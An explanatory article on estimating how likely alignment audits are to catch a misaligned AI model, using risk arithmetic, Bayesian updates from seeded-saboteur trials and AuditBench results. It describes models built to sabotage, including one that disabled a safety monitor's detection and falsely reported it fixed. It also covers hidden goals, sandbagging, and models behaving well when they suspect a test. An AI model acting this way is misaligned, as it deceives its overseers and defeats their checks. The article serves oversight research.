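# Uncertainty about audit detection probability in estimates of AI catastrophe risk

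## What detection probability does in a catastrophe estimate

An alignment audit is an investigation of a trained AI model for hidden or dangerous goals and behaviours. Auditors talk to the model, put it into test scenarios or inspect its internal computations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains an automated audit that uses test scenarios. Each of its 16 scenarios gives the model a task and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself that the task doesn't require it to touch. In one, the model comes across a scheduled shutdown that it could disable, and in others it could rig an assessment that decides whether it stays in use. A second AI model scores how often the tested model takes the opportunity. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing techniques, including tools that read a model's internal activity. Some of these tools answer plain-language questions about that activity.

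Developers use audits as evidence that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its alignment assessment the second numbered claim in its case on sabotage. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the audit was to detect the danger if the model were dangerous. Nobody knows that probability well, and an estimate of catastrophe risk can change greatly depending on the value used.

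The arithmetic for handling detection probability comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and other systems whose worst accidents are too rare to estimate from past counts. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. It divides the work into building scenarios (chains of events that lead from a source of danger to harm) and estimating how likely and severe each one is.

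### The basic calculation

The scenario here is a short one. A developer has produced a dangerously misaligned model, meaning one with goals or behaviours that could lead it to do serious harm. The audit misses it. The model then causes a catastrophe. Engineers would draw this as an event tree, which starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard can succeed or fail. The probability of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it:

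R = p × m × h

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerously misaligned, m is the probability that the audit misses the misalignment if it exists, and h is the probability of catastrophe if a misaligned model gets through. The detection probability, d = 1 − m, is the probability that the audit finds dangerous misalignment, if it exists, and that someone acts on the finding in time. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them doesn't require the three events to be independent.

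The running example uses p = 0.05 and h = 0.1. All its inputs are invented. Real ones would be hard to defend because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports, experts disagree on how likely a loss of control over AI is. With no audit, m is 1 and R is 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200. With an audit whose miss probability averages 0.2, R is 0.001, or one in 1,000. The audit credit is the factor by which the audit divides the risk, which is 5 here.

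If p and h stay put, the credit is simply 1/m, which makes it very sensitive at the top of the scale.

| Detection probability d | Miss probability m | Risk R | Audit credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 100 |

Raising the detection probability from 0.9 to 0.99 seems like a refinement, but it cuts the chance that the audit misses a problem by a factor of 10, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, a large claim about the audit, cuts that chance by a factor of 2.5.

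The assumption that h stays constant may not hold, because audits do not miss misaligned models at random. The models they miss may well be the best at concealing themselves, and so the most able to do harm later. If h is 0.1 for misaligned models in general but 0.2 for those the audit misses, R is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002 and the credit falls from 5 to 2.5. The running example keeps h at 0.1.

### The stages of detection

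A detection probability, d, of 0.8 means there is an 80% chance that four things all happen, and only some of them depend on how good the auditors are. Evidence of the misalignment has to surface during the audit, someone has to recognise it, that person has to report it to people with the power to act, and their response has to work. Each stage has its own probability, given that the earlier ones succeeded, and d is the product of the four.

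Products of this kind shrink quickly. Four stages at 0.95 each give 0.81, roughly the figure in the running example, and four stages at 0.8 give 0.41. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor. If the organisation has only an even chance of responding effectively to a bad finding, d is at most 0.5 and the audit credit is at most 2, however skilled the investigators are.

*AuditBench* describes auditing games, in which human teams search a model for a behaviour that researchers have implanted, without being told what it is. In one earlier game, three of four teams found the hidden objective. That result is evidence about the first two stages only, because a team in a game has no commercial reason to withhold what it finds, and nobody has to cancel a product launch when it reports.

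Developers do address the later stages, but mostly qualitatively. For each pathway to catastrophic harm, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) separates the reassurance provided by the model's limited capabilities, by its apparent goals, and by the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour. A blog post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, describes a longer chain in which a model intent on harm would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would occur where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then contain the damage. Monitoring a model in use is a different safeguard from an audit, but the chain has the same multiplicative structure. According to the post, the risk model's terms have labels such as "low" and "somewhat low", which a reader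 can't multiply.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, supply numbers. They model the probability that an audit of an AI agent surfaces and reports a fault the agent itself missed. This probability is the product of three terms: the probability that the auditor catches the fault, the probability that the auditor reports it once it is caught, and a gate that is 1 if the fault leaves a usable record and 0 if it doesn't.

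In the worked case, an internal audit team checks one AI agent with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. Each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first missed. The team reports what it catches with probability 0.6. If a fault that the first agent missed leaves a record, it therefore has a 5.9% chance of being caught and reported. For faults that would show up only in tamper-evident records, the gate factor is 0, so that chance is also 0.

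Ghanem and Al-Bander call these parameters "declared rather than estimated". When they vary the shared portion of misses between 0.80 and 0.95 and the reporting probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. An outside firm with a different vendor's model, a rule-based checker and tamper-proof records reaches 77.3% even on the faults it handles worst, or 45.8% if the rule-based checker helps only with the faults it was written for. If these figures are used as values of d in the running example, only to show the scale, 5.9% would lower the risk from 0.005 to 0.0047, 45.8% would lower it to 0.0027 and 77.3% to 0.0011. The figures are not measurements of a real audit, and the case they analyse is a purchasing agent with faults such as duplicate invoices. The model also has no term for whether anyone responds to the report. It does show how one weak factor can make the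 product tiny even when the audit looks respectable.

### Before the audit and after a clean one

The figure of 0.001 is a forecast made before the audit, and it averages over everything the audit might report. Once the audit has come back clean, meaning it reports no dangerous misalignment, the relevant figure is the probability of catastrophe given that result.

Answering it takes one more number, the false-alarm rate f, which is the probability that the audit reports dangerous misalignment in a model that has none. It also takes some care with m. A misaligned model can get past the safeguards in two ways, because the audit reports nothing or because it reports the problem and the response fails, and only the first produces a clean audit. Suppose for simplicity that the response always works, so that m is also the probability of a clean audit for a misaligned model. Bayes' theorem then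 gives

P(misaligned | clean) = p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

With no false alarms, this is 0.01 / 0.96, or about 0.0104. Multiplying by h gives a risk of 0.00104, almost the same as the forecast. The risk rises to 0.00116 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and to 0.0021 at a rate of 0.5.

An extreme case shows why the false-alarm rate can't be left out. An auditor who ignores the evidence and condemns 80% of models at random has a detection probability of 0.8. The forecast before the audit is correctly 0.001, since the developer holds back four models in five. But a clean report from this auditor carries no information, so the probability of misalignment stays at 0.05 and the risk from a model that passes is still 0.005. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that their formula has no false-alarm term, and they want real auditors' false-alarm rates published next to their detection rates.

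*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises the possibility that a clean audit might be evidence of deception, because a capable model may mask unsafe behaviour while under evaluation. Under the formula, a clean result raises the probability of misalignment only if m is greater than 1 − f, that is, if misaligned models pass more often than harmless ones. That could happen if harmless models sometimes behave in ways that look bad while deceptive ones perform flawlessly. With m at 0.95 and f at 0.1, a clean audit raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.053. The more ordinary worry is that m is high and false alarms are rare, in which case a clean audit is still evidence of safety, but only weak evidence.

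### Chance and lack of knowledge

So far m has been a single number. Risk analysts distinguish two reasons for being unsure about an outcome, and a single number represents only one of them well.

*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses a safety relief valve to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. How many times a particular valve will operate before it fails is a matter of chance, and further study won't remove that variation, which is called aleatory uncertainty. The analyst also doesn't know the valve's true failure rate, but more data would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues think that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because there is little historical record, outsiders often lack access to the models, and even developers can't explain the inner logic of the systems that training produces.

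If an audit team catches 80% of misaligned models in the long run, whether it catches a particular one is a matter of chance. Analysts may also lack the knowledge to say whether the long-run rate is 80% or 40%. The distinction between chance and lack of knowledge depends on how the analyst frames the problem, as acknowledged in the NRC lecture. For one particular model, team and set of tests, the outcome may be almost settled in advance. A detection probability therefore refers, at least implicitly, to a class of similar models and audits, and part of the uncertainty is that nobody knows which class a new model belongs to.

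Kaplan and Garrick use *frequency* for the result of repeated trials, even if the trials happen only in a thought experiment, and *probability* for a degree of confidence. In their coin example, a person asked for the probability of heads on the next toss answers with one number. If asked what fraction of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, the person doesn't know, and should answer with a curve that spreads probability over the possible fractions. This curve is a probability distribution over a frequency, and it expresses second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the value of a probability.

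Averaging the curve gives the single number for the next toss, but that number doesn't determine the curve. The same is true of m. The 0.2 in the running example is an average over the values that m might have, and that average is enough for the formula when there is one model and one audit, with p and h fixed.

The full distribution over the detection probability d still matters because it determines how the risk estimate responds to new evidence. Suppose one analyst is certain that d is 0.8, while another thinks it equally likely to be 0.6 or 1. Both estimate the risk at 0.001. They then learn that the same team, using the same methods, missed a misaligned model last month. The first analyst's estimate doesn't change, but the second must rule out a d of 1, which leaves 0.6 and doubles the estimate to 0.002. This illustrates Kaplan and Garrick's point that a single number "is not a big enough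 concept" to communicate risk. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, nuclear regulators explicitly analyse the uncertainty in residual risk instead of relying on single-number estimates.

People who want a single number can choose from several. Suppose an analyst lists ten equally credible values of d in ascending order, repeating any value that deserves more weight: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1.

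- The mean is the sum divided by ten, which is 0.8.
- The median has half the probability on either side. It falls between the fifth and sixth values, at 0.85.
- The mode is the most likely value, 0.9.
- A percentile marks how much probability lies at or below a point. The 20th percentile is 0.6, because two of the ten values are 0.6 or lower.

The three point estimates differ because the list has a left tail of poor audits, which lowers the mean the most. Percentiles reverse when an analyst switches from d to m, because a low detection probability is a high miss probability. For example, a 20% chance that d is 0.6 or less is a 20% chance that m is 0.4 or more. The running example uses a smooth curve instead of a list of ten values. The curve is the Beta(4,1) distribution, which can result from a handful of audit trials. Its mean is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, the same as the list's, and it also has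 a long tail towards audits that catch very little.

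## Turning audit trials into a distribution

The counts behind Beta(4,1) come from a blind test that Anthropic published in January 2026. The test used seeded models, which researchers train to have a specific hidden behaviour. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, each audit of a seeded model is a trial that ends in a catch or a miss.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems and instructed it to sabotage work on real internal tasks. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning from the records and trained three saboteurs on what was left. One learned from records of a model told to do as much damage as possible. The other two learned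 from records of a model told to sabotage subtly, although those records included some blatant acts. When an auditor gave one saboteur a crashing safety monitor to repair in a test scenario, the model made the detection functions return empty results and reported the service fixed. The team calls the three saboteurs overt because it did not train them to hide from an audit.

The test included the three saboteurs and two harmless models. An internal version of Petri, a tool introduced in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), ran about 2,100 test conversations. Petri uses AI agents to test a model's behaviour in many invented scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours with the results to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless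 models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32 on average.

The automated agent did much worse without Bowman. Its summary report and average scores exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. The agent had usually scored the other two models' incriminating conversations correctly, but those scores barely affected the averages, which included thousands of other conversations, many of which showed erratic behaviour of some kind. Bowman found the incriminating conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores. The test therefore gives a detection rate of three out of three for the agent with a human and one out of three for the agent alone.

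### From three catches to Beta(4,1)

Suppose that before the test an analyst considers every value of d between 0 and 1 equally credible. This starting distribution, called the prior, is the uniform distribution, or Beta(1,1).

If the audit catches each saboteur with probability d, and the three trials are independent, it catches all three with probability d × d × d = d³. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this quantity, so the updated distribution, the posterior, is proportional to d³. The area under d³ between 0 and 1 is 1/4. Multiplying by 4 makes the total probability 1 and gives

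density of d = 4d³

which is the Beta(4,1) distribution. The probability that d is below some value x is x⁴. Solving x⁴ = 0.05 gives a 5th percentile of 0.47, and 0.5⁴ gives a 6% chance that the audit would catch fewer than half of such models.

For any counts, a Beta(a,b) prior becomes Beta(a + catches, b + misses), so the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), acts like one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss. Without the imaginary miss, the mean after three catches would be 1 instead of 0.8. For the agent alone, one catch and two misses turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(2,3), which has a mean of 0.4 and a 90% range from 0.10 to 0.75.

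The two harmless models give a little evidence about the false-alarm rate f. With a uniform prior, zero false alarms in two trials give f a Beta(1,3) distribution with a mean of 0.25. Using that mean in the formula for a clean audit raises the running example's risk from 0.00104 to 0.00138. The false-alarm count also depends on the threshold. Bowman saw some warning signs in the harmless models that he would have followed up in a real audit, and a company that held back any model with at least a 30% chance of sabotage, for example, might have recorded a false alarm.

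Like the auditing games, these trials cover only the first two stages of detection. The running example assumes that the last two, reporting and response, always work, so Beta(4,1) can represent d as a whole. If each worked with probability 0.9, the mean of d would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

### What the prior contributes

With three trials, the prior matters a lot. The usual alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5,0.5). Unlike the uniform prior, it gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with d or with some transformation of d. It has the same effect as adding half a catch and half a miss to the data, so three catches turn it into Beta(3.5,0.5).

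| Trials | Prior | Distribution for d | Mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with human, 3 of 3 | Uniform | Beta(4,1) | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Agent with human, 3 of 3 | Jeffreys | Beta(3.5,0.5) | 0.875 | 0.56 |
| Agent alone, 1 of 3 | Uniform | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | 0.10 |

From the same evidence, the uniform prior gives a mean detection probability of 0.8 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.875. The corresponding miss probabilities are 0.2 and 0.125, so this small difference in means raises the audit credit from 5 to 8.

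With enough data, the choice of prior stops mattering for d, but it still matters for the audit credit as long as the audit never misses. After n catches and no misses, the mean miss probability is 1/(n + 2) with the uniform prior and 0.5/(n + 1) with the Jeffreys prior. After 30 catches in a row, the credits are 32 and 62. The ratio between them grows towards 2 as the perfect record gets longer, because the only misses in the estimate of m are the imaginary ones from the prior. A single real miss shrinks the disagreement considerably. After 29 catches and one miss, the credits are 16 and about 21.

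Neither prior uses any knowledge of auditing. An analyst who knows something about auditing could instead build a prior from expert judgement, but would have to defend that judgement to readers who don't share it.

A confidence limit doesn't need a prior. If d were 0.37, an audit would catch three saboteurs out of three only 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05, and if d were lower, it would do so even less often. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is therefore 0.37. It is lower than both of the 5th percentiles for the same trials because it doesn't add imaginary catches to the data, as the priors do. It can't be used in a calculation that needs a whole distribution, because it doesn't assign probabilities to the values above 0.37.

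### AuditBench

Three trials can't show much about which kinds of misalignment an audit finds. *AuditBench* is far larger, with 56 models that were each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two methods of implanting it and two methods of training the model not to confess. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The weaker concealment method trained the model on cleaned-up versions of conversations in which it had confessed, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions.

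The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another AI model judges at least one guess correct. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
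|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Batches of text for the model to continue, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts asking the model to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts and collected the answers. The same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%, when the agent had to write each prompt itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it.

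The implanting and concealment methods made as much difference as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The gap was even wider for the best tool, which averaged 58.0% overall. Its success rates were 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained ones.

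Interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, raised the agent's success rate on the models that were easiest to audit but lowered it on the hardest. On document-trained models with weak concealment, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger concealment training, success was 3.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary chat on document-trained models and 3.8 points lower on conversation-trained ones. The honesty tool lowered success in almost every setting, partly because it often made models falsely report misalignment, which the agent then investigated.

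Some tools also help much more with particular behaviours than they do on average. One group of models argues against AI regulation when specific legislation is discussed. On the document-trained version with weak concealment, the default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into recognisable concepts, raised that to 8 by pointing the agent towards AI governance. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in plain language, raised it to 14. But two of the batch-prompting tools, which need no access to the model's internals, each raised it to 15.

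Detection rates were similarly uneven across behaviours. The default agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17. With the Petri summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor with both tools would have detected more of these behaviours than either average suggests.

It would be a mistake to use 35.5% directly as the detection probability of a professional audit, because some features of the benchmark make its figures too low for that purpose and others make them too high. The small model doing the auditing is the main reason they are too low. The allowance of ten guesses makes them too high. A reader who had spoken to the team called it generous in a comment on the *AuditBench* post, and an auditor at a company would have to work out which of the ten to believe. The same reader reported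 that the concealment training had worked on many behaviours but not at all on others, which raised the average success rate. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates provide no evidence about false alarms.

### Why 896 runs are not 896 trials

The default agent's 35.5% success rate is about 318 successes in 896 runs. Treating those runs as independent trials with a uniform prior gives Beta(319,579), with 90% of its probability between 0.33 and 0.38. That narrow range is wrong for almost any question a risk analyst would ask.

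The 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. If the agent finds flattery easily, all 64 runs on flattery will tend to succeed, and the last 60 will add little to what the first four showed. The *AuditBench* post reports that flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion show up in nearly every response, so ordinary conversation reveals them. Other behaviours, such as the secret loyalty to Russia, appear only in the right context, and the agent often never sees them.

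The loss of information has a simple formula. Suppose there are k runs on each behaviour, each run's outcome has variance σ², and any two runs on the same behaviour have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the runs are independent, and at ρ = 1 they all succeed or all fail together. The variance of the total for one behaviour is the sum of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², or

kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

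Independent runs would have a variance of kσ². Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the average with the same precision.

With 64 runs per behaviour and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.5 = 32.5. The 896 runs are then equivalent to about 28 independent trials, and the standard error of the average rises from 0.016 to 0.09. More runs on the same models would barely help, because the effective number of trials approaches 14/ρ = 28 as the number of runs per behaviour grows. Getting past that limit would require testing new behaviours.

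Even a perfect estimate of the average would leave a different question open. A developer auditing a new model faces one particular misalignment, which may be as easy to find as flattery or as hard as the secret loyalty. The beta-binomial model represents this. Each behaviour has its own detection probability, drawn from a Beta(a,b) distribution, and the runs on that behaviour then succeed independently with that probability. The mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two runs on the same behaviour is

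ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

Setting ρ = 0.5 makes a + b equal to 1, and a mean of 0.355 then gives Beta(0.355, 0.645). A Beta distribution with both parameters below 1 is U-shaped, with its probability concentrated near 0 and 1. In this case, a new behaviour's d has a 36% chance of being below 0.1 and a 10% chance of being above 0.9, with a median of 0.24.

The difference matters most to anyone who hopes to make up for a weak audit by repeating it. If each run succeeded independently with probability 0.355, the chance of sixteen runs all failing would be less than 0.1%. Under the beta-binomial model it is 27%, because this agent has almost no chance of detecting some behaviours, even over many runs.

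The data allow a rough check on ρ, which equals the variance of the success rates between behaviours divided by 0.355 × 0.645. *AuditBench* gives the default agent's counts for animal welfare and deference, 60 and 17 out of 64, and describes flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion as reliably found. If "reliably" means 90% of runs, the nine remaining behaviours must average about 12% for the overall rate to be 35.5%. If all nine had that same rate, ρ would be 0.54, and any spread among them would make it higher. If "reliably" means 80%, ρ is at least 0.41, and if it means 95%, at least 0.62. An assumed ρ of 0.5 therefore looks about right for this agent, or a little low.

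The auditing games of 2025 have the same problem in a more extreme form. *AuditBench* credits Marks and colleagues with a game in which three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its own training rewards. With a uniform prior, that result would give Beta(4,2), with a mean of 0.67. But all four teams investigated the same model, so the game tested four teams on only one example of misalignment. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator later won the same game 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning that game, but the tools for reading internals helped the agent little in *AuditBench*, so a result from one seeded model may apply mostly to that model.

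Clustering also weakens the saboteur test. Its three saboteurs share a parent model and a main training technique, and one person judged them all. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the three trials count as 1.5 independent ones. Reducing the three catches to 1.5 as well gives Beta(2.5,1), with a mean of 0.71 and a 5th percentile of 0.30. This correction is rough, and nobody can estimate ρ from three successes. The running example keeps Beta(4,1), so it somewhat favors the audit even before considering transfer.

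### Do the trials carry over?

The analysis so far covers only seeded models, but the risk calculation is about a model that became misaligned by accident in ordinary training and may be hiding it. More seeded trials don't settle whether results from seeded models apply to such a model, so the distribution needs a separate term for that uncertainty.

The simplest way to include it is a mixture. Let w be the probability that the trials carry over. If they do, d follows Beta(4,1). If they don't, it follows some more pessimistic distribution, here Beta(1,4), which has a mean of 0.2. That choice is an assumption, though it happens to lie close to the 22.2% that the *AuditBench* agent averaged on the hardest group of models. The mean of the mixture is

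w × 0.8 + (1 − w) × 0.2

and at w = 0.5 it is 0.5.

| Probability w that the trials carry over | Mean of d | Audit credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

Having a 10% doubt about transfer reduces the audit credit by almost a quarter. At w = 0.5, the distribution is as wide as it could reasonably be, with a 5th percentile of 0.03 and a 95th percentile of 0.97.

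The mixture also limits how much further trials of the same kind can raise the estimate. Suppose Anthropic tested 30 more overt saboteurs and caught every one. The optimistic half of the mixture would become Beta(34,1), with a mean of 0.97, but w would not change, because a perfect record on overt saboteurs is equally likely whether or not it carries over to hidden ones. The overall mean would rise from 0.5 to 0.59, and even an endless run of successes could not raise it above 0.6. Trials on models that are harder to catch would be more informative, even if the audit missed some of them.

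There are good reasons to put w well below 1, several of which Treutlein and colleagues list. A model that deliberately worked slightly badly, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch than one that deletes files. Catching it might require comparing average performance over many tasks, which they have not seen their automated agents do effectively. Some of the incriminating statements came from writing the opening words of a model's reply or reading its private reasoning, and those methods may work only on models trained the way these were. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

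*AuditBench* reports that in an earlier game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose. It also points out that narrow training like its own alters a small, readable part of a model, so its seeded models may be easier to audit than models whose problems developed more diffusely.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 163 models seeded with biases, including race, gender and age bias. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor limited to conversation found it (correlation 0.79). The models that matter most are those that conceal their goals, and by definition they avoid putting those goals into words. If the relationship holds for such models, success rates on seeded models that readily state their biases overstate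 d for them.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently because of it, which is called evaluation awareness. Treutlein and colleagues did not test for this, and a saboteur that behaved well whenever it suspected an audit could have passed their audit. Even without deception, results from invented scenarios have limits. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that its audits do not establish what the model would do in deployment or against live controls.

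Auditors are trying to make their tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had the auditing model draft, criticise and rewrite each move before sending it. For audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of realism comparisons that the audit won from 10% to 26%, and the model remarked less often that it was in a test. Both measures improved on all four models tested. This is only a modest reason to give newer audits a higher w, because the awareness measure counts only what a model puts into words. A model that noticed the test but didn't mention it would be counted as unaware.

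Making audits more realistic doesn't always expose more misbehaviour, either. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor a real codebase to draw on, a technique that others had found to make audits more realistic. They scored coding agents' cheating on impossible tasks from 1 to 10. In the two pairings of auditor and model that had shown appreciable cheating, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Showing the auditor records of the model's past behaviour on a related benchmark instead raised scores, in one pairing from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. In tests of whether models would follow harmful instructions, one of the two auditing models refused to run the audit under two of the three set-ups because its own safeguards had flagged the requests as a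 cybersecurity risk.

These scores show that small changes to an automated auditor's instructions can change what it finds, although the scores are not detection probabilities. A trial of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another. A developer that uses one configuration in its trials and a different one in its real audit should lower w for that reason alone.

In some respects, though, the saboteur test was harder than a real audit. Bowman used a lightweight version of the process and had only two hours. The harmless models behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated agent would have caught all three on its own if it had compared them with the released Sonnet 4.5. The audit also caught saboteurs that committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of responses on one set of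 ordinary coding tasks, so detection didn't require constant misbehaviour.

Auditing agents will probably improve as well. The *AuditBench* agent ran on a small model and often ignored useful tools, and its designers expect more capable agents to need less help using them. But the models under audit are improving too. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show the consequences. If detection gets worse as models grow, which is plausible for behaviour that survives because it evades audits, measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. The gap can close if detection instead improves with size. An analyst who knew the detection probability, d, could correct for missed failures by dividing the number found by d. Without d, the audit gives only an upper bound on the model's true alignment.

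The value of w should therefore depend on the kind of misalignment being estimated. For a model that sabotages openly and doesn't know it is in a test, the January 2026 trials are close to the real case, and a w of 0.9 would be defensible. For a capable model that hides its goals and behaves well under observation, none of these trials closely resembles the real case, and even 0.5 looks high. The running example uses 0.5 as its alternative to full transfer, but this number is a judgement and wasn't calculated from the trial results.

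## Carrying the distribution through one audit

The formula R = p × m × h takes a single value of m, but the saboteur trials produced a distribution for d, Beta(4,1). Monte Carlo simulation handles this by repeating the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input. The results form a distribution for the risk.

### The procedure

The NRC's 2017 guidance on uncertainty in nuclear risk assessments describes the steps for plant models with large numbers of components. For one audit they come down to this:

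1. Give each uncertain input a distribution. In the running example d has Beta(4,1), while p and h stay fixed at 0.05 and 0.1.
2. State which inputs depend on each other.
3. Draw one value for each input, respecting those dependences.
4. Calculate R from the drawn values and store it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then report the mean of the stored values and some percentiles, usually the 5th and 95th.
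6. Run the simulation again with more draws to check that the answers hold still.

The fourth root of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 follows Beta(4,1), because the probability that d is below x is x⁴. The random numbers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give detection probabilities of 0.56, 0.84 and 0.97, and risks of 0.0022, 0.0008 and 0.00013. Over many draws, the average risk approaches 0.001, and 90% of the risks fall between 0.00006 and 0.0026.

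A Beta distribution can only produce values between 0 and 1. Engineers often use the lognormal distribution for failure probabilities instead, but it has no upper limit. In *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, a note from NASA's Johnson Space Center, Collier and Reistle (2024) gave an event a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.5. When the software discarded every draw above 1, the mean fell to 0.33. If an analyst did the same with a miss probability, the unsuitable distribution would make the audit look better.

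EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the electricity industry's research institute, recommends also recording the percentage difference between the simulated mean and the result of putting each input's mean into the formula. In the running example, that result is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as the simulated mean apart from random error. A large difference would mean that some inputs are correlated, that the formula is not a simple product, or that the code has a bug.

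### How many draws are enough

The simulated mean has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the stored risks and n is the number of draws. In the running example σ is 0.00082, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.0000082, less than 1% of the mean. The NRC guidance recommends repeating the simulation with more draws each time until the standard error changes little or reaches a small value chosen in advance.

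Estimates from small samples can be inaccurate. Collier and Reistle sampled a lognormal event with a mean of 0.1 and found an error of 21.5% with 20 draws, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 20,000.

Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, turned the standard error into a formula for the number of draws:

n ≥ 4z²σ² / (q²μ²)

Here μ is the mean, z is 1.645 for 90% confidence, and q is the full width of the confidence interval as a fraction of the mean. Setting q to 0.02 therefore requires the mean to be accurate to within ±1%. Percentiles require a different formula, which depends on how densely the draws fall around the percentile. They usually require more draws, because few land near the end of a long tail.

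Deng worked out both numbers for lognormal distributions with different error factors. The error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so a larger factor means a wider distribution. The last row comes from applying the same formulas to the running example.

| Distribution of the risk | Draws for the mean | Draws for the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 170,000 | 236,900 |
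| Lognormal, error factor 3 | 16,500 | 54,232 |
| Running example, d from Beta(4,1) | 18,000 | 26,000 |

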